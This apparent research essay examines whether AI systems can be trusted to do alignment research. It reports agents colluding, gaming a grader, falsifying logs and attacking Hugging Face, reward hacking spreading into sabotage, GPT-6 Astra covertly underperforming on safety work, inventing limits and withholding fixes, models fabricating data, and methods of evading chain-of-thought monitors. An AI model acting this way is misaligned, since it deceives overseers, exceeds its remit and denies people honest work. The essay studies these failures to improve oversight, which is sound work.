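Pachocki describes two main ways to train for this. In one, another AI scores the model's behaviour against a written set of principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on whether the training covered enough situations. The other builds on what the model has already learned from human writing, for example by giving it more text that encourages good behaviour. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the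 goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this.

Both weaknesses are troublesome for automated research. An AI researcher constantly meets situations its training didn't cover, and developers will want it to keep working on problems that look hopeless.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides the most detailed public evidence of what happens when persistent agents have unreliable values. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days the three researchers spent at OpenAI studying the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages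 and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the grader would also check how they had got the answers, and they spent the following days trying to defeat that check. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

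This looks like score-seeking, and it also fits Christiano's argument. The agents already had a simple way to cheat, and expecting a penalty led them to look for elaborate ways to hide it. They tried to falsify the records of their own work, and more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small and easy to spot. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated grader. That is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

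Score-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped one another when they had nothing to gain, and that several volunteers ended their runs early. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take those risks. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together, so their willingness to help may have come from that training too.

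Agents also picked up goals from one another. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Others read the same messages and refused to take part, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, its training had evidently given it some relevant values, but whether an agent acted on them varied from run to run.

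### What the investigations leave open

Wijk and colleagues mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about its training.

The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators never noticed Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The figures for how many agents took part are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' aims.

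OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. It says this "may have contributed" to the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outsiders should be able to examine several questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

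OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task, even when they encounter new tools or persuasive peers. These measures target what went wrong in July, and OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different. It also found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. This is less reassuring for automated research than for ChatGPT's users, because it means that good behaviour depends heavily on the setting, and an automated researcher may work in a very different one.

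### How one bad habit spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a model that learns reward hacking also behaves worse in other ways. In *The Cheating Machine*, Bordoloi (2025) describes the result as a spiral into sabotage and deceit.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, known as reward hacking. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to appear aligned. They also asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, which is the kind of work developers want to hand over to automated researchers, and it tried to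 sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. One interpretation is that a model learns to see itself as a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. This remedy still leaves the developer with a model that cheats, and an AI researcher that cheats produces unreliable results even if it behaves well otherwise.

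Anthropic had deliberately taught its model about cheating and chosen tasks vulnerable to cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often such spread happens by accident. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that something similar can happen without anyone arranging it, if OpenAI is right that forbidden communication developed from permitted teamwork and that cheating in training encouraged cheating in the test.

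Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before. When the teacher was misaligned, the model trained on its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

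The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same original model, and mostly vanished otherwise. This is probably because training a student to copy any of its teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other ways, if both started from the same model. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed the effect.

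A company that trains its next model from scratch is therefore less exposed than one that keeps retraining the same model on its own output. But in either case, removing data that looks harmful may not be enough. If an automated researcher writes the data, it could unintentionally pass hidden traits to its successor.

### Twenty generations

Suppose that each generation of automated researchers helps to train the next, and that good aims pass on intact 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the aims survive 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Now suppose that a check after each generation finds and repairs 90% of the failures. Only 0.2% of generations then go wrong, and the chance of survival rises to 0.998²⁰, or about 0.96. In general,

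chance of survival = (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of failure in each generation, *c* is the share of failures that the checks repair, and *n* is the number of generations. All these figures are invented, and aims can also drift a little at a time instead of passing or failing outright. But the formula makes it easy to see how much depends on the checks.

| Assumptions, with 2% of generations failing before any repair | Chance that aims survive 20 generations |
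|---|---|
| No check | 0.67 |
| One check that repairs 90% of failures | 0.96 |
| Three independent checks that each repair 90% | 0.9996 |
| Three checks that all miss the same 10% | 0.96 |
| One check that repairs 90% at first, then four percentage points fewer each generation | 0.82 |

Three checks that share a blind spot are no better than one at catching the faults that fall within it. Real checks probably share some blind spots, because they come from the same companies and test for the same known faults. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, most of the bad behaviour researchers have seen so far is some version of reward hacking, and there is reason to expect that current safety techniques could fail together for the same reasons.

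The last row accounts for another difference between real failures and coin tosses. Each generation is more capable than the one before, so its faults may be harder to find. A method that worked on ten models may fail on the eleventh because that model can do something its predecessors couldn't. A good record with weaker models would then be a poor guide to the failure rate of stronger ones.

Dependence between generations can also help. If a training method either works every time or never works, and there is a 98% chance that it works, then the aims have a 98% chance of surviving all 20 generations. If it never works, people might notice at the first step, while the model is still weak. The dangerous case is a method that works at first but fails once the models are strong enough to do serious damage.

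The formula treats a missed failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic if the next generation can find and correct it. But a faulty model that does the checking, or chooses the successor's training data, may be unable to correct its own fault in the successor, or its aims may lead it to leave the fault in place. Anthropic has already tried having one model train another on a small scale, using Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8.

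Successors can inherit aims without any training. In the July attack, the agent that started the main message board gave its research on cheating to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Cotra worries that a more capable group of agents could hide inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and try to align them with its own interests. If the company replaced a faulty model, the new one could then take up the old one's project from notes left in a shared file.

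### Can developers learn from each failure?

Jan Leike thinks an AI researcher's aims can be made reliable and passed on to its successors. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which came out a few months before the attack, he argues, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work, goes further. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because AI has improved smoothly and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

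The attack offers some support for this view. OpenAI eventually noticed the agents, withdrew the model and changed its training. But in late May a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these sightings were. Learning from failures requires someone to recognise them in time. Cotra doubts that later warnings will be as clear, since the agents in July made little effort to hide from people.

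Pachocki still wants to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment. He says that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Christiano is more doubtful. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, unless they would all fail for the same reason. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, but people can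 use what they find only if the systems' aims are good enough at that point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the problem, think present methods cannot work. In their argument, which Carlsmith sets out in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, training selects for whatever drives happen to produce high scores, so a model ends up with strange, inhuman motives. These motives lead to good behaviour in situations like those in training, but to catastrophe in unfamiliar circumstances or in a far more powerful system. On this view, an automated researcher can't repair its successor's aims, because its own are wrong in ways that haven't yet come to light.

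The attack on Hugging Face fits part of this argument, since nobody at OpenAI set out to build agents that would give up their own tasks for a swarm. But some agents in the same swarm refused to join in, which is hard to explain if training produces only motives that fail under pressure. An automated researcher could also have strange motives and still do safe, honest work, provided that it reliably reported what it found and accepted correction. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger against giving such a system unchecked power than against using it for limited research while people can still detect and correct its faults.

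## How could anyone tell that an AI researcher is holding back or distorting its work?

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got less done on programming tasks when they looked like safety research. According to passages from the company's alignment blog that Zvi quotes, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks looked like safety research, and about 16% when otherwise matched tasks looked like capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

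OpenAI uses the term "covert underperformance" for any case where a system does worse on a task than it could and does not disclose this, whatever the cause. An automated researcher that did this would look much like one that had run into a hard problem.

OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra behaving abnormally in their own work before anyone tested for it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed account on a Chinese technology site, dates the first reports to 20 August. Astra was adding needless preliminary steps, dropping solutions that worked and blaming obstacles that didn't exist. A researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then switched to another model and moved ahead quickly.

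Complaints like these are weak evidence alone. A MIRI employee who goes by keltan had a similar experience with Astra, which needed hours of revisions on videos about existential risk but produced about twenty usable videos in an hour for a youth arts project. But the two sets of videos may have differed in difficulty, and keltan already disliked OpenAI.

### Strategy, doubt or wording

OpenAI controlled for difficulty by giving Astra pairs of technically identical codebases. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. OpenAI then left out certain runs to see how the gap between the two versions changed.

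| Runs included | Gap between framings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where Astra wrote of any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The most alarming explanation is that Astra deliberately held back on safety research. Zvi points out that a misaligned model could make sure its successors were misaligned too by sabotaging only the safety work. OpenAI searched many of Astra's reasoning records and found no evidence that it was trying to obstruct safety research, hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. But Astra usually didn't write down a decision to do less, so it might not have written down a motive either.

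When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap widened by half, which would make it about nine points. This is better evidence against a strategy, because a model secretly working against safety research would have no obvious reason to respond that way, while a model that found the tasks worrying would.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, thinks Astra may regard the tasks as "sketchy" but not want to refuse them openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, agrees that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse. In one case, Astra was helping to train a model to evade monitoring. It withheld a code fix because the fix might help the experiment, and it didn't tell the researcher. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objects that an aligned model would just say it didn't want to help.

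The last row of the table is weaker evidence for doubt as the explanation than it appears. Astra probably expressed doubt more often under the safety framing, so leaving out the runs with doubt removes more runs from that group than from the other. If Astra also tends to express doubt on harder tasks, the remaining runs are no longer well matched, and doubt could accompany poor performance without causing it.

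Terms from safety research might also trigger habits Astra learned elsewhere in training, without producing anything like a doubt. OpenAI found that the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and that in one test a grader scored covert underperformance higher than refusing or finishing the job. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the behaviour. The new names could have made the code harder to understand, but Sol had no such trouble with them.

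The safety research suffers whatever Astra's motive. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for the gap, and the evidence so far fits it best. The company could test this explanation further by telling Astra that each experiment is approved and what it is for. If the gap then closed, caution would be more likely, although a strategic model might also behave better after being told that someone was paying attention.

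### How many tasks would such a test need?

Whether a gap of six points is more than luck depends on how many items OpenAI marked, and IT之家 gives no number. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group to detect a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 10% and 16%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.2244 / 0.0036, or about 490 items under each framing. The measurement would still be rough, since an observed gap of six points would have a 95% confidence interval of about two to ten points.

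Smaller differences need far more data:

| Rates to tell apart | Independent observations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 16% | 490 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 0.11% and 0.25% | 14,400 |

The final row uses rates from requests that OpenAI staff made in their everyday work through Codex, the company's programming tool. Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capability requests. A laboratory could easily miss a difference that small unless it kept records of many thousands of requests. Similarly, unless OpenAI marked a very large number of items, the true size of the 0.75-point gap that remained after all the exclusions could be zero or several points.

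These figures hold only if the items are independent, and items from the same task usually aren't. If Astra abandons a task early, for example, it loses all the remaining items together. With *m* items per task and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the number of items needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For ten items per task and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so the test would need about 1,800 items under each framing, spread over 180 tasks. Comparing each task with its twin reduces the number needed, because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks.

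A matched test, however large, can only detect a difference between framings. A system that held back equally on both versions would show no gap. To detect that, researchers would need an independent estimate of what the system can do, such as its results on similar work before its latest round of training.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. Developers have other AI systems read this text for signs of trouble, and Pachocki describes the practice as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. The idea is to reward the model only for the result of its reasoning, so that training gives it no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

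This kind of monitoring has worked well on some models. Anthropic's monitor caught agents cheating in its August study largely because the agents wrote down their plans. But monitoring worked badly on Astra's underperformance. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the sessions its researchers complained about. In the matched test, after OpenAI excluded open refusals, removing every run with a written decision to withhold help reduced the gap by only 0.3 points out of five.

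Astra expressed doubt much more often than it stated a decision to withhold help. Its reasoning contained some ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety-related requests, compared with 2.9% of capability requests. A monitor could flag doubt instead, but it would produce many false alarms. Even if doubt accompanied every written decision to withhold help, reviewers would read about 32 flagged records for each one that contained such a decision. Some of the other 31 might involve underperformance that Astra never mentioned, and reviewers couldn't identify those from the text alone.

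Pachocki expects the chain of thought to become less informative for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning is no longer entirely unsupervised. Models are also getting better at controlling how they reason, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that outside safety experts raised the same concern when Astra came out, because it seemed to do less of its thinking in visible text.

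According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested on more than 13,000 tasks whether Astra could change its chain of thought when told to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In some tests where Astra had information that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning.

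These results show what Astra can do, but it may seldom do it unprompted. According to OpenAI's system card, the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Research usually needs a lot of reasoning. Still, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model can control its reasoning.

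A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of how well it controls its reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", so the 60.9% is best read as a minimum. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the next version, released in November, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. He accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage if they look at the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

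An AI's own notes have sometimes revealed distortion. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a Sol agent that couldn't find some historical figures. In its own working summary, it proposed making up plausible ones and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI's monitoring found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from Astra's. Astra could be about eight times less inclined to hide things, but part of the difference could be that it writes such intentions down less often, and these counts can't show which explanation is right.

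### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help where the text reveals nothing, because a model's internal activity produces its behaviour whether or not the model writes its reasons down. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to this activity. He compares interpretability today to neuroscience, where researchers can identify small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the whole system does.

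OpenAI's investigation of Astra included one experiment on the model's internals, in which the investigators altered its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. They suspected a particular set of training examples, because models trained on those examples became more likely to invent limits on what they were allowed to do and to stop work on safety grounds. The investigators worked out how training on the examples had changed the weights and subtracted that change from the finished Astra. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap between the framings disappeared.

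This links the underperformance to something inside the model that researchers can manipulate, which the chain of thought didn't do. But OpenAI's other experiments didn't show that the training examples alone could explain the behaviour, and developers don't normally subtract weights in this way. The subtraction may also have removed caution that OpenAI would want to keep. And it doesn't show what Astra was doing in any particular run, so researchers couldn't use it to detect that a run's results are incomplete.

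The matched tasks could supply examples for training a monitor to give such warnings. Researchers could record Astra's internal activity on both versions of each task and look for a pattern that appears when it does less than it could. But the two versions also differ in subject, so the monitor might learn to recognise safety research and give a warning even when Astra was working as hard as it could. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare good and bad runs on the same safety task, then change the suspected pattern and see whether the work improved.

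Changing a pattern on demand is still difficult. In the interpretability benchmark by Tan and colleagues, even features chosen by experts were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues on models with planted faults, the most useful tool used the models' written output rather than their internal activity.

### When a model recognises the test

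Developers still rely heavily on observing models' behavior. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed the company's main methods as fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and audits by AI agents. It acknowledges that these are proxies, since nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

Fixed tests check for faults that somebody has already seen. For example, if a model has hidden an obstacle from a user, OpenAI can write tasks that tempt models to do the same, then run every later model on them. These tests make it easy to compare models, but they cover only the faults people thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways none of the existing tests had captured. The company suspended staff access to the model while it built new tests.

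Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make a fixed test misleading. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of that fall may have occurred because o3 recognised that it was being tested.

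A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on those, so the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. Its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 95% of the tests. The measured rate falls to 0.25%, and the new model appears four times safer.

HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of the December post, describes a chart in which newer and more powerful models show more evaluation awareness on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. These are only the visible signs, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

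However, recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI studied "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it is being evaluated. To the company's surprise, models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they would misbehave. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. OpenAI suspects that the difference between tests and real work depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. A model that believes it is taking a test of hacking skill, for instance, might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

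Different tests can also rank models differently. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. But in simulated hacking exercises at the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. Astra's rate fell substantially when the institute said explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. Both results could be accurate, since one test used ordinary office work and the other hacking. Neither reveals much about how Astra would behave on a month-long research project.

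OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by building them from real conversations it has stored. It removes identifying details and has different models continue each conversation from the same point. When the work involves software tools, another AI model simulates the tools' replies. A capable model may notice an inconsistency in these replies and realise that the setting is artificial.

### Watching real work

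Observing real work largely avoids this problem, and it was how OpenAI found that Astra was underperforming. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) had already proposed a systematic version, in which reasoning models study how users respond and work out what went wrong. This method could pick up complaints like those the researchers made about Astra across thousands of conversations. But it depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and a user who has never seen a better attempt may assume that the task was hard.

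Comparing models on real work is also difficult, because staff use a new model for different jobs than the old one and rare faults may take months to appear. OpenAI's safeguards sometimes block an action before anyone can see what the model would have done next. Its automated monitors examine both reasoning and actions, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that they can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

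Detection can be slow as well. Mediafax describes an incident in which an internal model couldn't retrieve some revenue data, so it invented the figures and attributed them to the website the user had asked for. OpenAI discovered this ten days later. An unreleased model from the Astra family inserted unrelated instructions into its own working summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI didn't find them until 9 August. A research team working at the pace of the agents in Anthropic's August study could build a great deal on an invented result in ten days.

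### Who audits the auditor?

OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in other models. An auditor agent changes the target model's task or surroundings, watches how it responds and adjusts the next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. They have also found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user, which would be especially serious in a researcher.

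An audit can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, because the auditor deliberately creates conditions that bring it out. An audit that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* adds that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an auditor never raised false alarms and found such faults 58% of the time, as the best-equipped investigators did in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, a clean audit would lower that chance to about 4.5%. If the auditor relied on conversation alone, which had a 35.5% success rate in the study, a clean audit would lower it only to 6.7%. Both figures are optimistic, because the investigators in the study knew there was something to find.

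Auditing is safety research, and it includes the kind of work that seems to have made Astra hold back. IT之家 reports cases in which Astra removed some samples from a safety evaluation, or narrowed the scope of research into security flaws, without clearly explaining why. In another case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. If an auditor agent behaved like this, its report would look complete and the model under audit would seem safer than it was.

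A laboratory could test whether its AI auditors hold back on safety work by giving them models with planted faults and describing the task as a safety audit in some cases and as ordinary debugging in others. The faults would have to be equally hard to find in both groups. If the auditors found fewer faults when the task was described as a safety audit, the laboratory would have reason to distrust safety audits that reported none. To tell a detection rate of 58% from one of 48%, it would need almost 390 independent audits under each description, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the auditing model.

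## What evidence would justify relying on automated research?

Even if an AI auditor never held back, a laboratory would still have to decide what a system may do after a clean audit. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false, such as "the agent won't send data out of this computer" rather than "the agent is safe." A record of 5,000 runs in which the agent sent no data out is evidence for that claim. The safety case also needs an argument that the next run will be like those 5,000. That argument might fail if, for example, the next task requires a tool the agent has never had.

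### Starting from the gaps

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed sketching safety cases for alignment methods that don't work yet. The team takes a method, writes out what a developer would have to show before relying on it, and marks the steps that nobody can support. Each gap becomes a research problem, ideally one that a mathematician or economist could work on without training in AI safety.

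The team's first example is debate. A developer who trained a system through debate would have to defend four claims about it.

- **Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.** This could fail through "exploration hacking", where a model avoids trying certain moves so that training never gets a chance to reinforce them.
- **The game rewards correct answers when the system plays well.** Arguments with untraceable errors threaten this claim, and so do judges who are wrong in systematic ways.
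- **The system will behave in use much as it did in training.** Developers could keep training it as it works, but that wouldn't prevent every dishonest answer.
- **It is safe enough for the system to be right most of the time.** This depends on which answers are wrong.

To see why the last claim is difficult, suppose a system answers 10,000 research questions and gets 99.9% of them right. Ten of the questions are critical to judging whether the next model is safe. If the errors fall at random, there is only about a 1% chance that any of those ten answers is wrong. But a scheming system could get exactly those ten wrong and have the same overall accuracy. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer is decisive. This only helps if the decision doesn't depend on a few answers.

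The team hopes to base part of the argument on proofs that a training process would produce an honest system given enough data, time and computing power. Experiments would have to show that real training gets close to that result. In 2025 the team thought it was far from a complete argument of this kind.

### A short safety case

A laboratory might want to defend the claim that "this system may run alignment experiments without review of each step". Suppose the system is an agent like those in Anthropic's August study. It spends two days on an isolated computer looking for ways to make a small model less deceptive, and people examine its best method before anyone applies that method to a product. To support the claim, the laboratory would need to establish most of the following points.

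| Link in the argument | Support today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the experiments competently | Good, where there is a trustworthy score | Evidence on work that has no score |
| The agent can't do damage outside its test environment | Partial | Isolation that would have held in July, when agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Monitors notice misconduct | Partial | A measure of how much they miss |
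| The agent doesn't hold back or falsify results | Weak | A reliable test for covert underperformance |
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to real work | Weak | Tests that models don't recognise |
| People find wrong results before anything depends on them | Partial | Checks fast enough to keep up with the agents |

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports figures that Anthropic published on monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

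These figures show that the monitors operate at scale, but a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. To find out which, someone has to test the monitors by misbehaving on purpose. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because monitors reading the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. This is less reassuring if models can plan without writing much down.

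The links in the argument don't all have to be equally strong. If the isolation held and people reliably caught wrong results, a dishonest agent could do little more than waste the laboratory's time. For this limited claim, better isolation and checks on results are probably easier to achieve than proof that the agent has good aims. They would help much less if the agent were designing the checks.

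Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much longer argument of this type. It makes eight main claims about the danger from misaligned models, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports the latter with four claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic says that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If models hid their aims well, for example, the alignment tests and the lessons drawn from earlier models could both be wrong.

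In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Such complaints are at least easier to settle when claims are written down, because a critic can name the claim that should have changed.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

A laboratory might try to avoid much of this argument by testing the agent so many times that a serious failure seems very unlikely. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

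P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A laboratory that wants to rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. The last column below shows how many failures could still occur each day if 30,000 agents each did one run a day.

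| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03, or about one a month |

A single failure in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300. Getting back to 1 in 10,000 would take about 17,000 more runs with no failures.

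Computers could do 30,000 short runs quickly, but someone has to check that each run was clean. At an hour per run, that would take one person around 16 years of full-time work. If an AI checker does it instead and catches only 58% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5,800.

The formula also assumes that the test runs are representative of the real work. A model that recognises tests can pass all 30,000 and still misbehave afterwards. Two-hour tasks may reveal little about a project that lasts a month, and a new version of the model may need a new set of runs. The runs are also not independent if the agents can influence one another, as the agents in the July attack did. UK AISI wants theory as well as testing, partly because of these limits. It suspects that experiments on current models may provide too little evidence about later ones,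 and that a full formal proof may be too hard to get.

### How one threshold fared

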